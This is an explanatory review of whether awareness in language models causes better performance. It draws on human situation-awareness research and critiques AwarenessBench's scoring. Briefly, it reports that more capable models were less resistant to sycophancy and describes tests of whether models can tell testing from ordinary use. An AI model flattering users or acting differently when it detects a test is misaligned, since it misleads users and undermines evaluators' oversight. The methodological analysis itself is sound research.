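# Does awareness make AI systems perform better? The problem of causal direction between awareness and capability

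## The causal question and why a correlation cannot answer it

In research on artificial intelligence, awareness is a system's functional capacity to represent and use information about itself, other agents or its situation. A system can be aware in this sense whether or not it feels anything. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers have built tests of how well these models judge their own answers, recognise their limits, track what other people believe and identify the setting they are in. Models that do well on such tests also tend to do well at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Whether awareness causes any of that performance is an open question.

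In *AI Awareness*, a review of the field, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the causal direction between awareness and capability among the unsolved problems. Most of the work they cover aimed to improve reasoning, planning or safety. Little of it tried to improve awareness first and then measured what else changed. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether more awareness improves capability or whether general improvement also raises scores on awareness tests.

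This admission is in tension with the rest of their paper. In the abstract they make the plain causal claim that awareness "improves general capabilities". In a footnote they describe awareness as a deeper layer that regulates behaviour, citing cognitive science, which mostly studies people. Elsewhere they describe the awareness of most current models as "incidental artifacts of general performance tuning", which suggests that the effect runs the other way. These statements can be reconciled if, for example, a habit of checking one's work arises as a by-product of training on mathematics and then helps with mathematics. But that is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence in the review comes from systems in which awareness and several other things changed together.

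### Awareness, its proxies and performance

Li and colleagues sort awareness into four kinds according to its object.

- **Metacognition** is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student who feels unsure of an exam answer and goes back to check it is using metacognition.
- **Self-awareness** is knowledge of one's own identity, abilities and limits, as when someone who speaks no Portuguese turns down a request to translate a Portuguese letter.
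- **Social awareness** covers what other agents know, want and expect, and the norms they live by. If Alice hides a toy and Bob moves it while she is out of the room, a child with this ability expects Alice to look in the old place.
- **Situational awareness** concerns the surroundings and where they are heading. A driver sees brake lights far ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping and gets ready to brake. For a language model, this heading also includes telling a test from ordinary use.

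These categories can overlap. Li and colleagues classify a model's grasp of what it does and does not know as self-awareness, while *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 works, classifies it as metacognition. Li and colleagues concede that the overlap between the two depends on how a study is designed.

Researchers don't measure any of the four directly. They measure an awareness proxy, which is a test score or behaviour that they take as a sign of awareness. Performance is the score on a task that does not ask about awareness, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. General capability is whatever makes a model do better on most tests at once, and it depends on the model's size, data and training. The causal question is about awareness and performance, but the observed correlation is between proxies and performance, so a faulty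 proxy can mislead researchers even before they consider the direction of cause.

### What it would mean for awareness to be a cause

One family of theories explains causation in terms of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes the core idea as treating causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", and credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, with a modern framework built on it. On this view, awareness causes performance if changing awareness alone would change performance. An intervention is a change of this sort that an experimenter makes, rather than a difference observed between models.

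The word "alone" in the definition excludes any effect that the experimenter's change has on performance without passing through awareness. Indirect effects of awareness still count. If raising a model's awareness leads it to check its working, and the checking raises its score, the gain is an effect of awareness.

In one study in the review, a gain attributed to awareness may have another cause. Li and colleagues report a finding by Ni and colleagues that retrieval augmentation, which gives a model relevant documents to consult before it answers, can sharpen the model's sense of what it knows and "thereby" improve accuracy. That may be true, but the documents also contain answers, so even a model with no sense of its own ignorance would get more questions right. Because retrieval changes self-knowledge and supplies information at the same time, the rise in accuracy could come entirely from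 the information. Crediting awareness would require a comparison in which the model receives equally useful documents but its self-knowledge doesn't change, or one in which its self-knowledge improves but it receives no new facts.

The same difficulty affects the review's discussion of models that refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues cite training on human ratings as an example of a model recognising the limits of its role. In this training, people score a model's outputs and the model is rewarded for the ones they prefer. A model could learn to produce those outputs by forming a usable representation of its role or by learning directly which requests to refuse, and an improvement in its outputs is consistent with either explanation.

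### Four structures behind one correlation

Suppose that, across many models, awareness scores and performance scores rise together. At least four arrangements would produce the pattern.

**Awareness raises performance.** *AI Awareness* gives this explanation in its abstract. A model that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong can focus on those and correct some of them. If this is right, improving the model's self-monitoring alone will raise its task score.

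**Task training raises awareness.** Someone who has solved a thousand equations may have learned from the results what a wrong solution looks like. If models are similar, training them on a task should also improve their self-assessment, but improving their self-assessment separately would not change their task score.

**A common cause can raise both awareness and capability.** A larger model with better data gets better at most things, including mathematics and false-belief stories such as the one about Alice's toy. The results on these stories fit this explanation well. Li and colleagues cite a study by Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about 75% of such tasks, roughly the level of a six-year-old, while the earlier GPT-3 failed most or all of them. GPT-4 was also far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything else. Because social awareness was not the only thing that changed between the two models,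 comparing them cannot show that it contributed to the other gains.

**The measures or definitions overlap.** Here the correlation comes from counting one ability twice. For example, in chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Li and colleagues discuss this as evidence of metacognition in the text of their review, but note in a table that it improves tasks without being a test of metacognition. If writing out the steps counts as awareness, then awareness improves reasoning almost by definition. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built on the same four kinds of awareness, classifies causal inference and planning as situational awareness, though many people would call them reasoning.

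The scoring rule can also make measures of awareness and performance overlap. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can make measured metacognition look high by accident. Suppose a model says "I know this" to every question, and its self-knowledge score is how often that claim turns out to be correct. It would score 95% on a test where it gets 95% of the answers right, and 50% on a harder test where it gets half right. Its self-knowledge score would equal its accuracy on both tests, even though it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

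The structures come apart once somebody intervenes. The table gives what each predicts when it holds by itself.

| Structure | Raise awareness alone | Raise task skill alone |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness raises performance | Performance rises | Performance rises, awareness stays put |
| Task training raises awareness | Performance stays put | Performance and awareness both rise |
| A common cause raises both | Performance stays put | Performance rises, awareness stays put |
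| The measures overlap | Both scores rise, because they share content | Both scores rise, because they share content |

Raising awareness alone leaves performance unchanged both when a common cause drives the two and when task training raises awareness. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter also has to change task skill and see whether awareness changes. In the bottom row, the two tests share content, so raising one score "alone" has no clear meaning, and the experimenter has to rebuild the tests without the shared items. If the association then disappears, the overlap was producing it.

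Several of these structures could hold at once, and for current models that seems the most likely situation. Training on mathematics might teach a model to spot its own errors, which might then help it solve further problems. A larger model might do both better, and a benchmark might count error-spotting as both awareness and capability. The useful question is then how much of the correlation each structure accounts for, and for which kind of awareness. There is no reason to expect the same answer for a model recognising its own errors as for a model recognising that it is being tested.

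Awareness could help a model while it answers a question, or earlier, while it learns. If an experimenter suppresses self-monitoring in a trained model and its score doesn't drop, that shows the model doesn't need self-monitoring while answering. Self-monitoring might still have helped the model learn the skill.

### How large a correlation a common cause can produce

It is tempting to think that a strong correlation must mean at least some direct effect. The arithmetic says otherwise.

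Put general capability *G*, awareness *A* and performance *P* on a common scale, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a large set of models. Suppose that awareness and performance each correlate 0.8 with general capability and have no other link. In a linear model, that means:

*A* = 0.8*G* + *u*  
*P* = 0.8*G* + *v*

where *u* and *v* are leftovers unrelated to *G* and to each other. On this scale the correlation between *A* and *P* is the average of their product. Multiply the two lines out, and every term containing a leftover averages to zero. What remains is 0.8 × 0.8 × (the average of *G*²), and since *G* has a standard deviation of 1, that average is 1. The correlation between awareness and performance is therefore 0.64.

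A correlation of 0.64 is large. It would show as an obvious upward slope on a scatter plot, and a statistician would report that awareness "explains" about 41% of the variance in performance (0.64 squared). Yet in this hypothetical world, raising awareness by a full standard deviation while holding general capability fixed would not change performance.

In a different world, there is no common cause, and each standard deviation of awareness adds 0.64 standard deviations of performance. The correlation is again 0.64, and the scatter plot can look identical, but the same intervention now raises performance by 0.64 standard deviations. If performance gains instead produce awareness, the plot can still look the same. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not show which of these worlds is the real one.

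Comparing only models of equal capability helps, but it only partly solves the problem, because researchers cannot measure general capability directly and must rely on benchmark averages. Suppose that such an average correlates 0.9 with true general capability, which would be very good, and that its errors are unrelated to everything else. In the common-cause world, it then correlates 0.72 with both awareness and performance. Adjusting for it reduces the correlation between awareness and performance from 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²), or about 0.25. A researcher could easily mistake that remainder for the contribution of awareness, when the true contribution is zero. The adjustment can also err in the other direction. If awareness helps models on the benchmarks that make up the average, holding the average fixed removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

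A weak correlation is also unreliable evidence that awareness doesn't improve performance. Liu and colleagues describe work by Sha and colleagues in which long written reasoning improved models' scores on digit-manipulation tasks but made their self-assessment worse. When a method improves performance but reduces awareness, the two can look unrelated, or even opposed, across a set of models, although raising awareness alone might still help.

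### What the reviews make of the question

Li and colleagues left the question of causal direction open, and a later, larger survey that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 does not raise it. Their section on why metacognition matters starts from the premise that metacognitive processes support cognitive outcomes and that building them into language models can therefore improve task performance. They then collect many prompts, added modules and training methods that their inventors call metacognitive and that raised scores on some task. On model size, they report a consistent association with metacognitive ability and suggest that such behaviour may emerge naturally alongside the better performance of larger models. That is close to a common-cause account, but the survey does not discuss how to choose between it and the premise that metacognition improves performance.

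Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which improving a model's ability to check its own solutions led to better reasoning. This appears to favour awareness as a cause of capability, but practice at checking solutions is also practice with solutions, so the result supports that view only to the extent that an equal amount of ordinary training would have improved reasoning less. Sha and colleagues found that small models trained on the written reasoning of large ones became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Liu and colleagues infer that better metacognition is "not an automatic byproduct of better reasoning". Sha's finding counts against the idea that any training on a task also brings awareness, but it comes from one narrow kind of task, and other training might have a different effect.

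Some evidence also suggests that awareness scores measure more than general capability. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models could use their own confidence, without asking them to report it, and found differences between models of similar capability. He suggests that post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial learning from text, may play a part. If so, the two kinds of score only partly overlap, and it should be possible to change one without changing the other. But a difference in awareness between two equally capable models doesn't show what the extra awareness contributes. If anything, their equal capability counts slightly against the view that awareness matters a great deal to performance, although something else may have compensated in the less aware model.

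Li and colleagues make two further complaints that help explain why the problem of causal direction has lasted. One is that AI has no counterpart to the teaching by which people learn to reflect on their own thinking. They argue that unless models are first trained for awareness, it is hard to separate its contribution from that of general task skill. This complaint is somewhat overstated, since their own tables include work by Kapoor and colleagues, who trained models on graded answers to produce calibrated confidence, and by Cheng and colleagues, who trained models to decline questions they could not answer. There were more such attempts by the time of the 2026 survey. The complaint still holds for most of the literature, in which researchers invoke awareness after a score has gone up.

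Finally, they object that tests for the four kinds of awareness differ so much in form that results rarely carry over from one to another, and that there is no principled way to say how much awareness a given capability would require. A claim that "awareness improves performance" may therefore rest on a confidence test in one study and a false-belief story in the next, and there is little reason to think the two measure the same thing.

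They propose three remedies: training objectives and evaluations that reward and measure awareness directly, unified benchmarks across all four kinds of awareness, and causal inference methods, meaning ablations and counterfactual interventions. An ablation removes or disables a component to see what stops working. Unified benchmarks would give a cleaner measure of the correlation but would not show what causes it. Training for awareness is an intervention, but rewarding good self-assessment also gives the model more practice on the underlying questions, so it needs a comparison model that had the same practice without the reward. Ablation comes closest to changing awareness alone, provided the disabled component served awareness and little else.

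## Situation awareness in pilots and operators: a cause of performance or another name for it?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, faced the problem of causal direction long before AI researchers did. Since the late 1980s they have used the term situation awareness for an operator's grasp of what is going on in a cockpit, a control room or an operating theatre. Many of them treat it as a cause of good and bad outcomes. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, a paper on measurement and training, cites Hartel, Smith and Prince, who reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading causal factor. Critics replied that situation awareness might not be a cause.

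### Endsley's model and the freeze-probe test

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley developed the best-known model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a pilot may perceive from the instruments that the aircraft is at 3,000 feet and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. At the level of comprehension, the pilot understands that the descent is too steep for this stretch because the hills below rise to 1,500 feet. At the level of projection, the pilot works out that the aircraft will hit them in about a minute.

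Deciding to pull up is a separate step from being aware of the hills. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and stresses that awareness is distinct from decision and action. In Endsley's theory, awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A pilot may see the hills and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, or may miss them and happen to turn away in time.

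The standard measure of situation awareness is a freeze-probe test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blank the screens. An air traffic controller might then have to say which aircraft are climbing and which two are on course to come too close. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record. They measure performance separately, for instance by counting how often aircraft come too close during the session.

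### The charge of circularity

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepted situation awareness as a description. Saying that a crew lost it can be a fair summary of what happened. He objected to treating it as a causal agent inside the operator's head, because awareness then risks becoming "the cause of itself". He called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a causal explanation. He wanted researchers to look for causal relationships between the design of human-machine systems and the resulting performance.

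*Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial introducing a debate on the concept, describes the circular reasoning that critics had in mind, in which an error is attributed to the operator's lack of awareness and the evidence for that lack is the error itself. If investigators explain a crash into a hillside this way, no finding could show the explanation to be false.

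This affects how much the review of 200 mishaps can show. If the reviewers inferred a lack of awareness from the mishaps themselves, their finding does little more than restate that the mishaps occurred. Even if they had independent evidence, the sample included only mishaps, so it can't show whether crews lose track of the situation just as often on flights that end safely.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended this criticism to folk models, commonsense explanations that replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into things researchers can measure. They also thought such models could not be falsified and were easily stretched to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to relax when automation is running, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen note that the criticism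 also covered lost situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered critics of situation awareness in 2008. They argued that it is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and that the concept can be falsified. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, argued that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. In the debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduced, she added that the concept is useful for diagnosing how to improve a system's design, and that using it does not mean blaming the operator.

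The defenders are right that the freeze-probe test measures awareness separately from performance. A controller can answer every question correctly and still let two aircraft come too close because the radio is slow. Another can answer badly on a quiet day and still keep aircraft apart because none are near each other. The claim that awareness improves performance could therefore turn out to be false, so it isn't circular. But this defence doesn't apply to an accident report in which nobody measured awareness and investigators inferred that it was poor from the accident itself. Even where a separate measure exists, it only makes the causal claim testable, and researchers still have to find out whether the claim is true.

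### How well awareness predicts performance

*The validity of situation awareness for performance*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, is the largest study of this question. It pools 678 correlations from 77 papers that used ten different measures of situation awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings the more aware operators may do slightly worse. The team concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

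A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variance in performance. A common cause such as experience could produce the whole correlation if it correlated only about 0.51 with both situation awareness and performance, since 0.51 × 0.51 is about 0.26.

Endsley had reached a much more favourable result in her own review, largely because of how she chose which results to count. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers behind her figures for how well awareness predicts performance, in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley had given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

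Both steps push the result upwards. The typical paper in the reanalysis reported three correlations, and the typical sample was 24 people. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test of that size would reach significance about 41% of the time. A paper with three independent tests would get at least one significant result, and so earn full marks, about 79% of the time (1 − 0.59³). The averaging also inflates the result because it leaves out correlations that miss even the looser threshold, which is about 0.27 for a sample of 24.

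| | Endsley's selection | All reported correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Treatment of non-significant results | left out | included |

Of the 241 correlations in the reanalysis, 222 were below Endsley's mean of 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, because the reanalysis could not include another 139 associations that 14 of the papers tested but either left out or described only as non-significant.

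Endsley selected pairings of awareness and performance measures because "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is reasonable because knowing another aircraft's heading should help a pilot avoid a collision but may not affect fuel use, so an average over every possible pairing could hide a strong effect in the pairings that matter. But she used statistical significance to decide which pairings were relevant. Under that rule, researchers could never discover that a relevant kind of awareness had failed to help. To find that out, they would need to choose the pairings before seeing the results and then report all of them.

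A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. It lists performance as an "outcome" of awareness, but the same association would appear if practice improved both operators' task scores and their answers to questions about the situation.

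These results fit neither side of the older dispute well. If situation awareness were just another name for performance, the two scores should agree closely, and they don't. Noisy tests explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose both measures had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores was real. The correlation without noise would then be 0.26 / 0.7, or about 0.37, which is still far from 1. So what the awareness tests measure seems distinct from performance, as Parasuraman and colleagues said. But such a weak average correlation is poor support for treating awareness as critical to performance, or for judging a new display by awareness scores alone.

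The correlation between awareness and performance also doesn't measure the effect of improving awareness. A better display might raise a pilot's awareness score and also make the aircraft easier to fly, just as retrieved documents can improve a language model's self-knowledge and also give it answers.

### Awareness as an ability to succeed

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) applies a related idea to artificial systems, from robot swarms to medical image classifiers. It cites Endsley's concept as a precedent for discussing awareness without any claim about experience, but defines awareness differently, as a set of abilities to take in information, keep it and use it to pursue a goal. A system has an ability if it would succeed reliably, and not by coincidence, at relevant tasks across a range of conditions. To show spatial awareness, a robot that found its way to a shelf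 once would have to do so again in different layouts, with different lighting and obstacles. A thermostat doesn't qualify as aware, because it responds to temperature but can't adapt that response or combine it with other information.

They want evaluations to predict how well a system will do its tasks and to describe it through abilities general enough to compare across systems. For robots they suggest five provisional dimensions: spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive (recognising and adjusting possible actions) and self-awareness (here, monitoring the robot's own body). Flach had moved toward a similar approach in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley that discusses the view that the mind is a means of adapting to the demands of situations.

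This definition makes successful performance part of awareness. A robot that failed at every relevant task, in conditions that suited it, would have no awareness in Meertens and colleagues' sense. In Endsley's model, by contrast, a pilot could understand every situation perfectly and still fail through bad decisions.

It becomes harder to say that awareness causes success, because "the robot finds its way because it is spatially aware" starts to resemble "the glass broke because it was fragile". From such sentences we learn that the glass would have broken under a light knock and that the robot didn't just get lucky, but not what in the glass or the robot was responsible. On the tasks that define an ability, awareness and performance correlate because their measures overlap.

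The distinction between competence and performance gives Meertens and colleagues a partial answer. A robot with a jammed wheel may fail at a route it is able to navigate, and a robot with no general ability may succeed once by chance, so whether an ability produced a particular success is a factual question. The problem remains for the claim that an ability explains reliable success across all the tasks that define it.

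Their best answer is that an ability measured on some tasks can explain success on others. Suppose researchers want to know whether self-awareness helps delivery robots. In a test hall, they loosen wheels and cover sensors, and record how reliably each robot detects the fault. Then they count how many parcels each robot delivers on time over a month. Fault detection might predict on-time deliveries well, or not at all, because faults are rare or constant checking slows the robots down. The claim can therefore be tested, provided the researchers choose the fault tests in advance. If they could decide afterwards that a robot with poor delivery figures had never really been self-aware, their reasoning would be circular in the way Flach described.

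Predicting performance across tasks still doesn't establish what causes it. A better-built robot may detect more faults and also drive faster. To find out whether detection contributes to performance, researchers would have to switch it on and off in the same robots and change nothing else.

Meertens and colleagues see a role for experiments of this kind. They judge awareness mainly by behaviour to avoid assuming which mechanisms it requires, but they accept that switching abilities on and off can reveal what each contributes. They describe a study by Lee and colleagues of a robot swarm moving boxes in a simplified logistics task. The experimenters varied whether the robots knew a box's exact location or only its quadrant, and whether they could diagnose a fault or only detect it. The swarm with the highest level of both abilities was not the most efficient. Meertens and colleagues conclude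 that more information need not improve performance, and that a system may do best when it is "just aware enough".

If awareness simply meant success at the task, the study could not have shown that greater awareness can fail to help. This finding was possible because the experimenters varied the information available to the robots, and Meertens and colleagues call these variations levels of awareness. That usage is closer to Endsley's concept than to their own definition. On their strict definition, exact locations would not have increased the robots' awareness if the robots never used them to succeed reliably.

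One reasonable reply is that exact locations improved the robots' ability to find boxes, while the experiment measured the swarm's efficiency. Supporting that reply would require a separate test of how well the robots find boxes. Such a test would be a manipulation check, which measures whether an intervention changed what it was meant to change.

The same approach can work for language models. Meertens and colleagues count judging one's own confidence and knowing when to opt out as metacognitive abilities. Researchers could measure how well a model declines history questions it would get wrong, and test whether that predicts its success at writing programs. They would have to score the programs only on whether they run correctly, because giving credit for declining would again build part of the correlation into the scoring.

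## AwarenessBench: awareness scores compared across 18 models

In human factors research, awareness scores and performance were distinct and only weakly correlated. For language models, the nearest equivalent is AwarenessBench, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, on 14,381 items. Because they compared finished models without altering them, their results are correlations, and their interpretation depends on what went into the scores.

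### How the benchmark works

AwarenessBench divides the four kinds of awareness from *AI Awareness* into 15 functions. All four people who wrote that review also worked on the benchmark.

| Kind of awareness | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Metacognition | List the conditions it used to solve a problem; match its confidence to its accuracy; rate itself on a questionnaire written for people |
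| Self-awareness | Judge which questions it can answer; know what a program cannot do; recognise its own writing; give stable answers about its preferences |
| Social awareness | Track other people's beliefs; infer implied meaning; judge what is acceptable in a given country; interpret social cues |
| Situational awareness | Infer causes; recognise attempts at misuse; plan; tell training, testing and ordinary use apart |

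Li and colleagues calculate a model's total by averaging the function scores within each of the four kinds of awareness, then averaging the four results. Each metacognitive function therefore makes up a twelfth of the total, and every other function a sixteenth. For most functions, the score is the share of correct answers. Almost half of the 14,381 items are repeated attempts at the same 453 expert-level questions.

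Three of the functions reuse questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. The first set tests knowledge of how the model differs from a person, for example that it doesn't need three meals a day. In the second, the model has to identify which of two continuations of a text it wrote and which a person wrote. In the third, it has to judge whether a passage comes from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Knowing more chemistry wouldn't help a model with any of these tasks, although better reading comprehension might.

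AwarenessBench totals range from 45.8 to 66.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 64.2 and GPT-5-Thinking at 63.6. Smaller or older models such as Qwen3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku generally scored lower. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness tends to improve with size and more advanced design. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so would any other causal structure in which awareness and capability rise together.

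Li and colleagues also tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers on a subset of 153 questions. The best model scored 66.8 on this subset, and the engineers averaged 66.7. The median model scored 57.9 and was especially weak in self-awareness, partly because of how the team scored people. After three pilot participants answered every self-recognition question correctly, the team gave all the human groups 100 on that function without testing them. They also dropped two other self-awareness functions that didn't suit people, so knowledge boundaries was the only self-awareness function they measured in all 36 people.

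### Is awareness a distinct capability?

Li and colleagues argue that awareness is a distinct capability, because progress in reasoning or language modelling doesn't always improve it. Part of their evidence is that scores on two functions tend to fall as the total score rises. The first is monitoring one's own reasoning, tested by having the model solve a problem containing irrelevant conditions and then list the conditions it used. The second is keeping a stable self-image, tested by asking the model a question such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" in ten separate sessions and measuring how often the answers agree.

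These declines count against the view that general capability raises every kind of awareness. They are more striking because each function is part of the total it was compared with, which pushes the correlation upwards. But the scoring may explain some of the decline. Li and colleagues score reasoning-monitoring only on problems the model solved, so a strong model may have to account for harder problems than a weak one. Agreement between repeated answers depends partly on how much randomness the generation settings allow. A model could also always choose vanilla without having any representation of itself.

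The other main piece of evidence is a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which have almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Li and colleagues report that the two models' awareness totals differ by 24.2 points. That figure is inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because the highest and lowest of the 18 totals are only 20.3 points apart, and DeepSeek-R1, at 64.2, can be at most 18.4 points ahead of any other model.

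An appendix has another set of totals, which appears to cover only the 11 functions that people were also tested on. In that table, the two models are 17.0 points apart. The highest and lowest models differ by only 23.4 points, so the figure of 24.2 doesn't fit there either.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 59.70 | 55.62 | 4.08 |
| Self-awareness (knowledge boundaries only) | 57.33 | 28.26 | 29.07 |
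| Social awareness | 57.81 | 45.43 | 12.38 |
| Situational awareness (without misuse) | 69.92 | 47.40 | 22.52 |
| Average | 61.19 | 44.18 | 17.01 |

The corrected gap of 17 points is still large, so the general observation holds. But about three quarters of the gap comes from knowledge boundaries and situational awareness, the parts of the benchmark where ordinary task skill affects the score most directly.

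### Task skill inside the awareness scores

Planning and causal inference together make up half of the situational awareness score. In the planning questions, the model sees stacks of coloured blocks and a list of permitted moves, and must choose the sequence that achieves a goal such as putting the orange block on top of the red one. People could reasonably call this situational awareness because the model must track the blocks' positions, but it is also a standard reasoning task. The best models chose the right plan more than 96% of the time, while some did no better than the 26.7% expected from guessing. Planning counts for one-sixteenth of the total score, so a 70-point difference in planning changes the total by about 4.4 points, more than a fifth of the gap between the top and bottom models.

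Suppose training a model on planning puzzles raises its awareness total by four points. If its score on a separate reasoning test also rises, the two scores will correlate, but only because both partly measure reasoning.

The knowledge-boundary score has a similar problem. The model first answers the 453 difficult questions. In a separate conversation, it sees each question again and answers yes or no to whether it knows how to solve it. Li and colleagues count two outcomes as successes: a right answer to a question the model said it knew how to solve, and a wrong answer to one it said it didn't.

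*score* = (right answers claimed as known + wrong answers disclaimed) / all questions

Under this formula too, a model that always says "I know" gets a score equal to its accuracy. If it gets 40% of the questions right and a later version gets 80% right, its measured self-knowledge doubles from 40 to 80, even though the later version is no better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

The problem also arises when a model's claims vary. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and claims to know a share *c*, chosen at random. Its score is *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.9, the score is 42 when accuracy is 40%, and 74 when accuracy is 80%. Without any change in self-knowledge, better accuracy raises the score if the model claims to know more than half of the questions and lowers it if the model mostly says "I don't know". To remove this effect, researchers need a measure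 such as type-2 sensitivity, which reflects how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how many are right.

This problem can also affect the confidence score in the metacognition section, but less. The model gives a percentage for how confident it is in each answer, and Li and colleagues measure how far its confidence is from its actual accuracy. They describe this score as entirely independent of whether the answers are correct. That is true for a model that adjusts its confidence to match its accuracy, but not for one that is always 90% confident. Such a model would score 50 at 40% accuracy and 90 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence stayed the same.

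In practice, the choice of formula makes a large difference. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared two measures of calibration. One was the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 0.955. The other measure grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy, much as AwarenessBench does. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly measures accuracy.

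The knowledge-boundary score equals 1 minus the Brier score if a yes counts as 100% confidence and a no as 0%. The squared error is then 0 when the claim matches the result and 1 when it doesn't, so the average error is the share of mismatches. This is good reason to expect the knowledge-boundary score to depend heavily on accuracy, even though a confidence score based on the same questions might not.

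In an appendix, Li and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, its knowledge-boundary score fell from 65.9 to 56.3, its metacognition score rose from 41.1 to 47.1, and its average across the four kinds of awareness hardly changed (50.9 to 50.1). This suggests that more reasoning doesn't automatically produce higher awareness scores. The comparison is closer to an intervention than anything else in the benchmark, because it compares two settings of one model. But it covers only that model, and it doesn't test whether awareness improves performance, because the experimenters changed the amount of reasoning, not awareness.

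The selection of questions also distorts the scores. To make the social and causal tests harder, Li and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B had all answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the 18 models in the results, and it had answered every removed question correctly. Its score on these tests is therefore lower than if the team had removed easy questions by some other method.

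Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from reasoning, but their tests of the two share some questions. They measure reasoning with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which also supplies 198 of the 453 questions in the knowledge-boundary and confidence tests. Shared questions would usually make the two scores look more alike, so awareness could be more distinct from reasoning than their comparison suggests, though a benchmark built this way can't show by how much.

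### Controlling for general capability

An obvious next step is to compare models of equal general capability, which requires a way to measure it. Ren and colleagues built such a measure because they suspected that many safety benchmarks were really tests of capability, which would let developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing.

They began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. After putting every benchmark on the same scale, they found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, and they used each model's position along it as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings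 agreed.

The results varied between tests, and Ren and colleagues found them hard to predict. Capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 with scores on a test of whether they avoid common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. But more capable models tended to be less resistant to sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer a user prefers (a correlation of −0.67). Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate more closely with capability than tests of how models tend to behave.

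The results also weaken the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Chatbot Arena ratings correlated at only 0.62 with the capability score, so two models with nearly the same rating can differ considerably in capability. Qwen3-235B could have a lower awareness score simply because it is worse at reasoning.

Running the 15 functions of AwarenessBench through the same procedure would take few resources and would show which ones mostly measure capability. It wouldn't show the direction of causation. If awareness improved performance on many tasks, it would help make the 12 benchmark scores rise together, so an awareness test would correlate strongly with the capability score. Ren and colleagues' other comparison, with the amount of computing used in training, is more informative about direction, since a trained model's awareness can't affect how much computing its developers had already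 used. A strong correlation with training compute would support the idea that scale raises awareness, but would leave open whether awareness then raises anything else.

Given a capability score for each model, a researcher can calculate the partial correlation between awareness and performance. The researcher predicts each model's awareness from its capability score and records the error, does the same for performance, and then correlates the two sets of errors. If capability were the only link between awareness and performance, and the capability score were perfect, the errors would be uncorrelated.

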